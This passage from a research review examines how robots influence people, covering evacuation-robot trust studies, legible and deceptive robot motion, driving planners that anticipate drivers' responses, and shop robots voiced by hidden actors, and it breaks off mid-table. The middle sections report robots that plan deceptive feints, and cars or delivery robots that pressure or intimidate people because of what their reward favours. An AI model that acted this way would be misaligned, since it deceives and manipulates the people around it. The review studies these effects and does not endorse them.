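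The team then tried to make the robot less convincing. For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. People still followed it afterwards, and began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. In one version, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room. The study had 42 participants in all, but these extra groups were very small. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, lists five people in one and six in another in his talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

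The experiment had no group that faced the smoke without a robot, so the researchers could compare the result only with how people usually behave in a fire. People have a strong habit of leaving through the door they entered. Everyone in the main experiment broke that habit, which makes the robot's influence plausible.

It is harder to say why they broke it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations the researchers raised. The participants may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. According to Wagner's talk, they did not find the emergency very realistic, and few noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. They also said they trusted the robot.

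People also had some reason to follow the robot. Someone who sees a machine labelled as an emergency guide may assume that the building's owner installed it and gave it a map of the fire exits. Seeing the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room weakens that assumption but doesn't disprove it. If people followed it for that reason, the influence was informational, as in the picture game where adults followed robots on questions they could not answer themselves. The dark room is better evidence of too much trust, because people could see that it was a bad way out.

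### Later tests with crowds and other buildings

In a real fire, people would also see what everyone else was doing. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an online experiment in which Wagner and Mollik Nayyar added a crowd running the opposite way from where the robots directed people. Participants controlled a figure in a virtual building. A robot led them to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then an emergency began. In one version, a robot offered to lead them all the way to an exit. In the other, robots stood along the route, each pointing to the next. The table shows how many people followed.

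| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

A robot that moved with people was much more persuasive than robots that only pointed. But a crowd reduced the influence of both kinds of robot, and by more than an earlier mistake did. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people tend to form calm, orderly crowds in emergencies and follow them. The 26 people at Georgia Tech had no crowd to follow, which may partly explain why none of them ignored the robot.

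It is unclear how well experiments in virtual buildings predict what people do in real ones. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes, whereas participants in a real building filled with smoke did. Wagner says attempts to confirm his laboratory's simulations with physical experiments have had mixed results.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger physical experiment, in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead the 112 participants to a distant, less familiar exit. Of these, 95.28% followed its guidance. Waiting times did not differ between one robot and several, but people got out faster when several robots shared the job. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and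 Wagner, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which a robot leads each person to a cubicle before the alarm and makes no staged mistake. The result is therefore good evidence that people follow evacuation robots, but it adds little on whether they keep following one that has failed.

Other experiments have found both less and more obedience. Wagner cites a test by Boukas and colleagues (2015) in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. In his talk, he also describes a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which students had to decide whether to let in a robot waiting at a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% let it in, although the students had recently received a security warning. Fifteen said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

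Researchers still know little about what produces this trust. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, describes the effects of three factors as speculative: people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency, and how humanlike the robot is.

Engineers disagree about whether robots should guide people. Wagner wants an evacuation robot to act as an authority figure so that people obey it, provided it can be relied on to do no harm. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) proposes that robots should give up guiding and mainly keep out of the way, partly because people might blindly follow a faulty one.

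A robot in a corridor affects people's routes even when it isn't guiding them, so keeping out of the way is also a decision about movement. Wagner mentions that Jiang and colleagues (2016) used robots as moving obstacles near exits to make a modelled crowd leave more efficiently. Nayyar and Wagner suggest that an evacuation robot may even need to move as if it is about to hit people to make them step aside.

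### A tall robot and a short one

A robot's size can affect how people respond to the same movement. Faber, Grishko and colleagues tested this in *A Matter of Height* (September 2025) with a robot that looked like a piece of furniture. Each of 44 students completed a ten-minute task in an armchair. A researcher then said the experiment was over and went to fetch confirmation of the student's course credit.

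While each student waited, a service table on wheels drove in and stopped 1.1 metres away. A hidden operator drove it with a games controller, and it made no sound or gesture. It was 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres tall for the others. A tablet on the table showed an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question survey, and students could stop after every 25 questions.

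About as many students picked up the tablet from the short table (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22). But students who encountered the short table answered more questions (132.9 on average, compared with 80.6) and reported less discomfort (1.87, compared with 2.74, on a nine-point scale).

People, in contrast, tend to comply more with someone tall. The result also differs from a 2013 study by Rae and colleagues, cited by Faber and colleagues, in which people who spoke through a remote-controlled robot had less authority when the robot was shorter than the listener. Perhaps height gives a person authority, even on a screen, but makes a moving table threatening. Faber and colleagues suggest that the short table seemed cuter. It may also matter that the students were sitting down, so a table 132 centimetres tall would have loomed over them.

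The evidence is weak because the difference in the number of questions had a p-value of 0.05, on the usual borderline for statistical significance, and the experiment has not been repeated with other kinds of robot. None of the students attributed their answer to the robot's features. They said they had wanted to help, were curious or had to go and study. These explanations may be right, since the difference could be due to chance. But if the effect is real, the students did not notice it, which would fit Reeves and Nass's view that people cannot observe such responses in themselves.

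### How an observer infers a robot's goal

Faber's team had to build and compare two tables to find out which had more influence. A robot can instead calculate a movement's likely effect before making it, if it has a model of what people will conclude from what they see. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, based such a model on the idea that observers expect others to act efficiently. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles, a person watching assumes that the target is the bottle for which the arm's path is more efficient.

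The model gives each possible goal *G* a probability, based on the path so far:

P(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) × P(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

Here *S* is the starting point and *Q* is where the robot is now. *C* is the effort of the path it has already taken, and *V* is the least effort needed to get from a given point to the goal. P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula works with any measure of effort. Dragan and her colleagues used the square of the robot's speed, added up over the whole movement. The formula gives a goal a lower probability the bigger a detour the robot's path so far would be on the way there.

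Suppose an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to want the left or the right bottle. The arm starts straight towards the right one. This path is perfectly efficient if the robot wants the right bottle, but one unit less efficient than the best path if it wants the left one. The odds are then e⁰ to e⁻¹, which gives the right bottle a probability of 73%. If the arm swings out further to the right, the path might be one unit less efficient than the best path for the right bottle and three units less efficient for the left one. The odds are now e⁻¹ to e⁻³, so the less efficient movement makes the goal clearer, raising the probability to 88%.

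Legible motion is the path that makes the robot's true goal as probable as possible to someone watching. To find it, the robot searches for the path that maximises

∫ P(true goal | path up to time *t*) d*t*

usually with extra weight on the early part of the movement, when it is most useful to know the goal. Predictable motion is different. It is the path that someone who already knows the goal would expect, which is normally the direct one. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict, as they do in the example of the bottles. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* points out that animators at Disney also exaggerate movements, and that the mathematics produces this exaggeration by itself.

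A robot can make its goal clearer by exaggerating its motion, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's path could stray from what observers expected. People became significantly better at telling the robot's goal when the motion stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues also found signs that people worked more fluently with a robot whose motion was legible. Most people would welcome this kind of influence, since it helps them by accurately showing what the robot is trying to do.

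### Paths that hide the goal

The same calculation can also make a robot's motion deceptive. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had the robot minimise the probability an observer would assign to its true goal, instead of maximising it. In the example, the wide swing to the right is legible if the robot then takes the right bottle, and deceptive if it takes the left one.

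*Deceptive robot motion* (2015) extends this work and reports seven user studies. In the first, six members of the public and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a dot that had to reach one of several targets. The members of the public exaggerated the dot's movement towards a wrong target before turning it to the right one in 67% of cases, switched between targets in 14%, and kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible in about 5%.

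The model can imitate all three strategies by optimising a different quantity for each. For exaggeration, it maximises the probability of the wrong target. For switching, it maximises the probability of first one target and then another, and for ambiguity it keeps their probabilities as close together as it can. It predicts that exaggeration should deceive people most, because the observer will be confident of the wrong answer rather than unsure.

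Next, 234 online viewers watched part of a path and guessed where the dot was going. The model's path, the animator's and one drawn by a member of the public all deceived them more than a straight line did. Near the end, however, 65% of viewers could tell the goal from the model's smooth path. The path drawn by the member of the public hovered around the wrong target, which hid the real goal for longer. In a further test with 313 viewers, exaggeration was the most deceptive strategy, as predicted, followed by ambiguity and then switching.

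The method also worked on a robot arm with seven joints. Viewers who saw it head for the wrong bottle guessed that this bottle was its target, because the path would have been an inefficient way to reach the other one. Some trusted the principle of efficient action so firmly that when the arm finally changed direction, they explained away this evidence against their guess, for instance as an adjustment of the arm's grip.

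People do not always suspect a robot of tricking them. In the sixth study, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would take and grab it first. After two practice rounds without tricks, the robot feinted. Seven people thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had drawn the path by hand.

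After the feint, the players rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, although this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust appeared to drop more among players who thought the feint was intentional, but the groups were too small to be sure. One player trusted the robot no less, because it had broken no rule. Others accepted that it had played by the rules but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

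A feint becomes less effective if people come to expect it. With only two bottles, a robot that always feints toward the wrong one reveals its real target to an experienced opponent. Dragan and colleagues describe this as a game in which the person wins a point for guessing the target correctly and the robot wins one if the person guesses wrong. The robot's best strategy is to signal its real target half of the time, at random, so that its movements give the person no clue. Their last study confirmed that the exaggerated path, which works best for a single deception, stops being effective when the robot has to deceive someone repeatedly.

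### Planning through another person's response

The people in most of these studies only watched and guessed. On a road, people also respond to what they see, and *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) showed how a planner can take that response into account. Self-driving cars had usually treated other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting where each one would go and then planning a path around it. A car that plans this way may wait a long time for a gap in traffic because its plan doesn't account for other drivers making room for it.

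Sadigh and colleagues replaced the fixed prediction with a model of how the driver chooses. They estimated what drivers care about, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and avoiding a crash, from examples of people driving. For every action the car might take, the planner then works out the driver's best reply, and picks the action that is best for the car given that reply:

reply(*a*) = the driver's action *b* that maximises *R*_driver(*a*, *b*)

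car's choice = the action *a* that maximises *R*_car(*a*, reply(*a*))

*R* stands for reward, a score for how good an outcome is. The car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The model assumes the driver can tell what the car is about to do and responds to it. This assumption avoids an endless chain in which the car predicts what the driver predicts about the car, and so on.

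Suppose a car wants to merge into a busy lane. It can edge in or wait, and the driver behind the gap can brake or hold their speed. The car scores these outcomes as follows.

| Car's action | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in | 10 | −100 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 |

If the car edges in, the driver can brake and lose a few seconds or hold their speed and risk a crash. Braking is better for the driver, so the planner predicts it. Edging in is then worth 10 and waiting 4, so the car edges in. A planner that assumes the driver will hold their speed values edging in at −100 and waiting at 4, so it waits. Both planners have the same goals and the same information about the road, but only the first uses the driver's wish to avoid a crash.

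The first planner therefore depends heavily on its model of the driver. If the driver brakes with probability *p*, edging in is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds 4 only when *p* is above about 94.5%. A driver looking at a phone could easily be less likely than that to brake, but a planner that treats the driver's best reply as certain would still edge in.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with people in a driving simulator. They gave the car extra reward if the driver slowed down, changed lanes or crossed a junction first, but didn't tell it how to achieve this. To slow the driver down, the car pulled in front of them. To make them change lanes, it moved partly into their lane, and to get them to cross first, it backed away from the junction a little. The drivers generally responded as the planner intended. The planner chose to back up because its model of the driver predicted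 that the driver would then go first. It had no concept of politeness, though a person who saw the car back up would probably have taken it as a polite signal.

### Learning influence from experience

A planner of this kind needs someone to describe what people want, but newer methods learn from data how people respond. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, used video of 14 people following a robot to build models that predict where an evacuee will be next. These models only make predictions, which are meant to help engineers test guide robots in simulation. But a planner could use a similar model to compare several routes for the robot and choose the one people are most likely to follow.

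Other systems learn how to influence the people or robots they interact with. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), Xie, Losey and colleagues studied a robot whose partner or opponent changes strategy between rounds in response to what the robot did. Their system compresses the other player's strategy into a few numbers and learns how the robot's behaviour changes that strategy. It then learns to steer the other player towards strategies that benefit the robot, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to higher reward. The researchers tested the system in several simulations and a real game of air hockey.

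Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on existing recordings of people playing a cooking game together, because learning by trial and error on people would be slow and sometimes dangerous. The system combined parts of different recordings into ways of influencing a partner that no pair of players had shown in full. It could lead people who were playing badly towards a better strategy. This helped in the game, where both players shared a goal, but the method works with any reward its designers choose.

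A robot's influence can weaken as people learn how it behaves. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb and colleagues (2023) found that a standard method, which chooses the robot's actions by predicting how people will respond, became less effective when the same person met the robot repeatedly. For example, a driver who has seen a car edge in several times can learn that it will stop if they keep going. Making the robot harder to predict helped it keep its influence. This approach resembles the best strategy in the bottle game, where the robot must sometimes be honest so that nobody can learn to read its feints. However, it sacrifices some of the clarity of legible motion.

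*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) addresses the danger of relying on a wrong prediction. Its robot may influence a person only while it can still back out safely if the person does not respond as expected. In a simulation where a person and a robot arm reached for objects on the same table, the robot was less cautious than one that assumed worst-case behaviour from the person, and it still had a high safety rate. Under this rule, the merging car could edge in only while it could still stop or pull back. The rule protects people from collisions, but not from giving way more often than they would like.

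### Influence that nobody planned

In many of these experiments, the researchers wanted the machine to influence people, but a planner can also do so when nobody has asked it to. The car in the worked example is rewarded for moving into the lane, not for frightening the driver, but it edges in because its calculation includes the driver's reaction. A learning system can influence people without an explicit model of them. If a delivery robot is rewarded for speed and people step aside whenever it fails to slow down, reinforcement learning will favour not slowing down. The robot can end up intimidating people without any engineer deciding that it should, and without any instruction to do so in its reward function. This matters for any definition of manipulation that requires an intention.

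In their work on deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to plan deceptive paths can also measure how deceptive an ordinary path would be, and so avoid misleading people by accident. Before moving, it could calculate how probable its true goal will seem at each moment and reject paths where that probability falls too low.

Such a check depends on how accurately it models the observer. The model predicted that viewers would be undecided when they saw the ambiguous path, which ran straight between the two targets. Many were, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one target or the other.

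## Robots in shops

Shops are a hard test of a robot's influence because customers spend their own money and can walk away. Shop robots also talk more than most robots in the movement experiments. They greet people and recommend products aloud, so customers respond to their speech as well as their looks and gestures. Researchers can count how many people stop, how many go in and how many buy, and a robot may raise one of these numbers without changing another.

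### A robot outside a bedding shop

*From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day experiment at a Japanese shop that sells mattresses and pillows. The shop had no robot on four of the days. On four others, a childlike, 28-centimetre-tall humanoid robot called Sota greeted people at the entrance and talked about the products. On the remaining four, the same robot stood on a white display unit about 1.7 metres high, with a sample pillow in front of it. Sota used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of language models for conversation and had no hidden operator.

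The researchers used video to follow people from the street to the till. In the table, the second row shows percentages of all passers-by, and the rows below it show percentages of the people who stopped. The counts of people are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | No robot | Robot | Robot on display unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 (0.73%) | 328 (1.50%) | 497 (2.48%) |
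| Had a clerk approach them | 29 (19.73%) | 44 (13.41%) | 24 (4.83%) |
| Entered the shop | 47 (31.97%) | 66 (20.12%) | 47 (9.46%) |
| Entered straight after a clerk's approach | 13 (8.84%) | 5 (1.52%) | 4 (0.80%) |
| Got more than 30 seconds of help inside | 27 (18.37%) | 20 (6.10%) | 20 (4.02%) |
| Bought something | 17 (11.56%) | 18 (5.49%) | 13 (2.62%) |

The robot doubled the share of people who stopped, and the display unit more than tripled it. But those who stopped were less likely to buy. These changes nearly cancel out, because

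purchases per passer-by = share who stop × share of those who then buy

Without the robot, 0.73% of passers-by stopped and 11.56% of those bought something, which is about 8.4 buyers for every 10,000 passers-by. With the robot, 1.50% stopped and 5.49% of those bought something, or 8.2 buyers per 10,000. With the display unit, the shares were 2.48% and 2.62%, or 6.5 buyers per 10,000. The three results do not differ significantly. Since about twice as many people stopped with the robot, it would have raised sales only if more than about 5.6% of them had bought something. For the display unit, the threshold was about 3.4%.

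The experiment had too few buyers to show whether the robot helped or harmed sales. For the robot without the display unit, the counts are compatible with anything from half as many purchases per passer-by to nearly twice as many. Both purchase rates count the same buyers, so they seem to leave out any customers who walked straight in without stopping.

Much of the extra attention came from children. Children on their own made up 3% of those who stopped when there was no robot, 29% when there was one and 40% when it stood on the display unit. The share of adults without children fell from 76% to 25% and 18%. Their number also fell, from about 112 to 81 and 89, so the robot didn't attract more of these adults and may have put some off.

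The fact that children do not buy mattresses explains only part of the fall in purchases per person who stopped. Assuming that no unaccompanied children bought anything, the share of buyers among everyone else who stopped still fell from about 12% to 8% and 4%. Many of these other people were parents who had stopped because a child was interested. The manager told the researchers, "We don't actually want child traffic," and said the products in question cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen.

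When the robot stood on the display unit, the clerks approached about one in twenty of the people who stopped, compared with about one in five on days without it. Several said they did not want to interrupt a conversation with the robot. They found it hard to tell when the conversation was over, because the robot sometimes paused to process a question or misheard it. Some waited until a child had lost interest. The clerks were also less keen to approach people who did not seem to be shopping.

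The number of people whom clerks led inside fell from 13 to 5 and 4. The robot therefore did more than add curious people to the usual shoppers, which would have lowered the share led inside but not the number. With the display unit, three times as many people stopped as on days without a robot, yet the same number went in. Song and colleagues suggest that the unit created a separate space at the door, where people could chat, touch a pillow and leave satisfied.

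The robot kept clerks away from customers, although nobody had designed it to. If the clerks' explanation is right, this happened because they treated the robot's conversations as they would treat a colleague's. The experiment cannot show how many sales the shop lost as a result, since the clerks may have been right that most of the people they left alone were not going to buy. Testing a robot that ends its conversations by handing customers over to a clerk would help to find out.

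### Chocolate shops where sales rose

In *From stopping to shopping*, Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues (2021) compared a humanoid robot with a tablet kiosk in front of a chocolate shop at Brussels Airport. Passers-by touched the robot's screen 26 times as often as the kiosk's, and for longer. More people looked at the shop and went in when the robot was there, and the shop made more sales and took more money on those days.

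This shows that a robot can outdo a tablet, but a shop could also have neither. *In or out?* (De Gauquier, Brengman and colleagues, 2021) included that option at a Belgian chocolate shop, using 42 hours of video split equally between a robot outside the shop, a robot inside it and no robot. The robot stopped twice as many people when it was outside as when it was inside, but was better at getting people to enter when it was inside. But the outside robot led to more transactions and more spending than the inside one. The number of people who enter a shop, like the number who stop, can therefore be a poor guide to sales.

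A human employee may be better than a robot at bringing people into a shop. *Customer-Facing Social Robots in the Grocery Store* (Eriksson, Kuvaja Adolfsson and colleagues) summarises a later study that De Gauquier's team ran at a chocolate shop and published in 2023. The robot drew more attention than the employee, but more people entered the shop when the employee was there.

Price and the need for advice could explain why the robots sold chocolate but not bedding. People can buy a box of chocolates on impulse and without advice, and a parent may buy one to please a child who noticed the robot. A mattress usually takes longer to choose, and the bedding shop relied on its clerks to help customers try one. The airport's passengers may also have had time to spare. None of the studies varied the price or the need for advice, so this explanation is untested.

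### Bread recommendations from a hidden actor

Song and several of the same researchers had earlier tested robots in a small bakery in Osaka. *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2022) describes the 11-day trial, in which two Sota robots were in the shop for eight days. One invited people in from the street, and the other recommended six of the shop's 50 or so kinds of bread. A hidden operator spoke through each.

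Average daily sales were 19% higher on days with the robots than on the same weekdays two weeks earlier, and 1% lower on days without them. The number of customers hardly changed, so the increase came from people spending more. Fewer of the recommended breads were left unsold at closing time on robot days (3.0 on average, compared with 7.6), while the robots made no difference to leftovers of the other breads, which suggests that the recommendations worked. But the robots were there only from Thursday to Sunday, and the days without them were Monday to Wednesday. The comparison with earlier weeks accounts for the usual differences between weekdays, but an unusually good weekend could also have raised sales on the robot days.

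The robot at the entrance had the same difficulty as the one outside the bedding shop. About 3% of passers-by stopped, and more than half of them spoke to it, but only 37% of those conversations related to the bakery's products. Many people asked about the robot itself or tested how well it could talk.

Inside the shop, customers were more likely to buy recommended bread when the robot spent longer giving them instructions, such as to look at a particular loaf and put it on their tray. Each extra second of instruction was associated with an 83% increase in the odds of buying. Describing the bread in detail had no clear effect, so the robot may have influenced customers through spoken instructions rather than arguments for buying the bread. However, the operator chose whom to instruct and may have spent longer on customers who already looked tempted.

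The researchers then returned to the bakery with one robot on Fridays and Saturdays for six months. *New Comer in the Bakery Store* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2024) reports a questionnaire that 378 customers answered as they left. One question was whether they had bought at least one of the recommended breads, and the table shows the percentage who had.

| How often the customer visited | First meeting with the robot | Second or third meeting | Later meetings |
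|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 22.9% | – | – |
| Monthly or less | 26.7% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Weekly | 8.3% | 33.3% | 47.8% |

Weekly customers bought more of the recommended bread the more often they had met the robot, but other customers did not. Song and colleagues suggest that these weekly customers had fixed habits, which they changed only after getting to know the robot. People who came less often had fewer habits to change, but they met the robot too rarely to form a relationship with it.

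Each customer answered only once, so the table compares customers who had met the robot often with others who had not. Regular customers who disliked the robot could avoid it by shopping on other days, so those who had met it often may have been mostly people who liked it. The shop did not provide detailed sales data, and the study had no comparison without a robot. Nearly half of the weekly customers who had met the robot most often bought a bread it recommended, but some of them might have done so anyway.

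It is also uncertain whether the customers were forming a relationship with a robot, because a professional voice actor in her twenties spoke for it in every conversation. Software raised the pitch of her voice to suit the robot's childlike body. The staff knew about her, but the researchers presented the robot to customers as autonomous. She had to mute her microphone before coughing or laughing, and she could not say that she had travelled anywhere, because the robot could not travel. She could remember a regular customer's last purchase and recommend something different.

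The staff noticed that the robot was especially persuasive with children. When it praised a type of bread, some children asked their parents to buy it, then came back to tell the robot that they had. Other parents left their children talking to the robot so they could shop in peace.

The study therefore shows what a skilled performer may be able to sell through a small robot. According to the study, existing software could handle many tasks, such as greetings and announcements, but not high-quality small talk. Language models have since made small talk much easier to automate. Even so, the model-driven robot at the bedding shop paused during conversations and misheard questions, which a voice actor would mostly have avoided.

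CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company with a large advertising business, employed four of the bedding study's five authors, two of the first bakery study's five and three of the second bakery study's six. The company has a commercial interest in new ways to promote products. The second bakery paper declares funding from CyberAgent and says that the company took no part in designing or analysing the study, but it also says that Song, a CyberAgent employee, collected and analysed the data. The company's involvement is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the work, although the same group did publish the disappointing results from the bedding shop.

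### Clerks who treat the robot as a colleague

Customers who don't know whether to take a robot seriously can look at how the staff treat it. For *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (2023), Okafuji, Song and colleagues placed a Sota robot in each of two bakeries, one in Osaka and one in Kyoto, for 15 days. Three of the five authors worked for CyberAgent. The robots again had hidden operators, all voice actors, who rotated between the shops.

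In one shop, the clerks largely left the robot to serve customers alone. In the other, they treated it as a colleague. When it announced that customers had arrived, a clerk thanked it and welcomed them. When it recommended the salt bread, a clerk repeated the recommendation. Sometimes it asked a clerk what was good that day and passed the answer on to the customers.

The researchers compared sales during the robot's six working hours each day with sales during the rest of the day, when it stood motionless in the shop.

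| | Recommended bread as a share of items sold, robot off | Robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks left the robot alone | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| Clerks treated it as a colleague | 7.1% | 8.6% |

Only the increase in the second shop, roughly five extra items a day, was statistically significant. Customers there were also about twice as likely to interact with the robot, and rated it more intelligent, useful, friendly and trustworthy.

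Okafuji and colleagues attribute the difference to the clerks' social influence. In Bandura's terms, the clerks were models, and customers could copy their acceptance of the robot. Their example was also informative, since someone who works beside a robot every day should know whether what it says makes sense. In most of the earlier experiments, by contrast, a robot set the example and people followed it.

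However, the clerks also recommended the bread themselves when they repeated the robot's recommendations, so customers may have been responding to the clerks' advice rather than to their trust in the robot. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by having the clerks chat with the robot about something other than bread.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The robots worked from 10 am to 5 pm with an hour's break, and people may want different bread in the early morning or evening. The researchers had no earlier hourly sales data to check this. There was only one shop of each kind, and the shops sold different bread.

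The clerks' example was also less informative than it looked. The clerks knew that a person was speaking through the robot, but the researchers had told them not to reveal this. Customers therefore had reason to think the clerks trusted a machine, when the clerks were getting on well with a human colleague.

### Gaze, distance and unrequested approaches

Salespeople look at customers, walk up to them and start conversations. Robots can do the same, and Okafuji and colleagues cite laboratory research in which gaze and gestures made robots more persuasive. But the same cues can put people off. *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity* (Mubin, Neupane and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which participants watched videos of a Nao robot in a shop scene, with the robot either near or far away and either using eye gaze or not. Participants liked the robot less when it was close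 and also used eye gaze.

One possible reason is that being near someone and looking at them both increase intimacy, so a stranger who does both can seem overbearing. The participants only watched videos, though. A real robot at close range might make people more uncomfortable, or it might seem harmless if it was as small as Nao. None of the field studies varied the robot's gaze alone, so they provide no direct evidence that a robot's glance at a product makes customers buy it.

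The evidence on robots that approach customers is better. The French business school NEOMA (2026) describes a series of experiments by Xingming Yang and her colleagues. Participants found it more intrusive when a robot approached them than when a human salesperson did, and the robot's approach made them less inclined to ask for advice and more inclined to leave. The researchers suggest this is because a robot's path is harder to anticipate. Having a salesperson nearby did not make the approach feel less intrusive. People responded better to a robot that stayed put or came only when asked, and they were more satisfied when they had a clear chance to decline.

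These results fit the experiment with moving service tables, in which students reported more discomfort when the taller table drove up to them. They also suggest that part of the problem is a lack of control, because a customer can ignore a robot by the door but has to respond to one that is approaching.

*AI service robots in physical retail* (Choi, Ki and Lee, 2026) reports five other experiments, set in fashion and skincare shops. Participants felt less judged by an AI assistant than by a human one, found it less intrusive and were less likely to want to leave early. An industry donation paid for part of the research.

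The two sets of findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of intrusion. Yang's team studied a robot moving towards a customer, while Choi and colleagues studied the customer's feeling that an assistant is judging their looks or budget. A robot that stands still and waits may avoid both problems. The balloon game also suggested that people do not feel judged by a silent robot, although in that game, this meant that the robot failed to influence them.

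*Hailers*, a study of salespeople who stand near shop entrances, reports that many shoppers feel uncomfortable with them because they expect high-pressure selling. A robot at the door might avoid this suspicion as long as people see it as entertainment.

A robot that entertains customers does not necessarily keep them in the shop. Rancati and Maggioni (2022), in *Neurophysiological responses to robot–human interactions in retail stores*, randomly assigned 50 people to a robot or a human seller in a shop selling Italian leather goods, and measured how absorbed they were with body sensors. The robot absorbed people more when it welcomed them and when it surprised them. More absorbed customers generally stayed longer, yet those with the robot left sooner than those with the human seller. The company Fedon1919 supported the study and supplied the leather goods.

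Customers' opinions of shop robots vary. Eriksson and colleagues put two robots in a Helsinki supermarket for a week in 2024. One showed the week's offers at the entrance. The other led customers about ten metres to a "secret offer", and at other times patrolled with food samples, stopping when someone got in its way. Fifteen of the 17 customers who answered the question strongly agreed that the robots were sympathetic, but three of 17 strongly agreed that they were unpleasant. The sample is too small to show much about customers in general, and people who disliked the robots may also have avoided the interviewers.

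### Novelty, speech and body

A robot may attract people simply because it is new, in which case its influence should fade as they get used to it. Most of the field studies were too short to detect this. At the bedding shop, the researchers alternated the three arrangements over the 12 days, which made the comparison fairer but could not show what would happen after a few months. De Gauquier and colleagues say a longer study is needed to rule out novelty as an explanation for their results. Novelty might last longer at an airport, because many passengers have never seen the shop before.

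The six-month bakery study is the best evidence on whether a robot's influence fades as customers get used to it, and it found no fading. Weekly customers bought less of the recommended bread at their first meeting with the robot than at later ones. Novelty therefore cannot easily explain their later purchases, although the customers who kept meeting the robot may have been those more inclined to buy what it recommended. In the two-bakery trial, the share of customers who interacted with the robot also rose slightly over the 15 days, from about 17% to 20% in one shop and from 32% to 40% in the other. However, the robots in all three shops had a human performer behind them, and customers might tire much sooner of an autonomous robot that repeated itself.

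The effect of what a robot says is harder to separate from the effect of its physical presence. The robot at Brussels Airport differed from the tablet in body, movement and novelty, and any of these could have attracted people. In the first bakery study, the robots were hidden on days when they were not working, so their bodies and voices were absent at the same time.

Two of the studies come closer. The robots in the two-bakery trial stayed in view when they were off, so the trial compared a motionless robot with one that moved and talked. In the shop where clerks left the robot alone, switching it on did not measurably increase sales of the recommended bread. At the bedding shop, the robot ran the same software with and without the display unit, but adding the unit raised the share of people who stopped from 1.50% to 2.48%. The increase probably came from how the robot looked and where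 it stood, since people can see a robot on a stand from farther away than they can hear a conversation about pillows.

A robot without a voice allows a more direct test. In *Media richness effectiveness*, Brengman, Willems and colleagues compared a talking humanoid robot, a silent one and a tablet kiosk. If people responded differently to the silent robot than to the tablet, that would point to the robot's body and movement, while a difference between the two robots would point to speech. Measuring the effect of movement alone would also require a silent robot that stood still.

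## What the cases have in common and which count as manipulation

The table compares ten cases from the experiments in which a machine influenced people mainly through its conduct.

| Cue | Who responded | Evidence | What people noticed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots agree on a plainly wrong answer | Children aged seven to nine, but not adults | One small experiment with children, several with adults | The answers | Nobody |
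| Three robots agree when the answer is uncertain | Adults | Two experiments with similar results | The robots' choices, which many gave as their reason | Nobody |
| An avatar copies head movements | Students in the first experiment | Mixed, and weak in the strictest test | Usually nothing | The speaker |
| A robot shares its stickers | Children aged 8 to 10 | One small experiment | The sharing | Whoever received the stickers |
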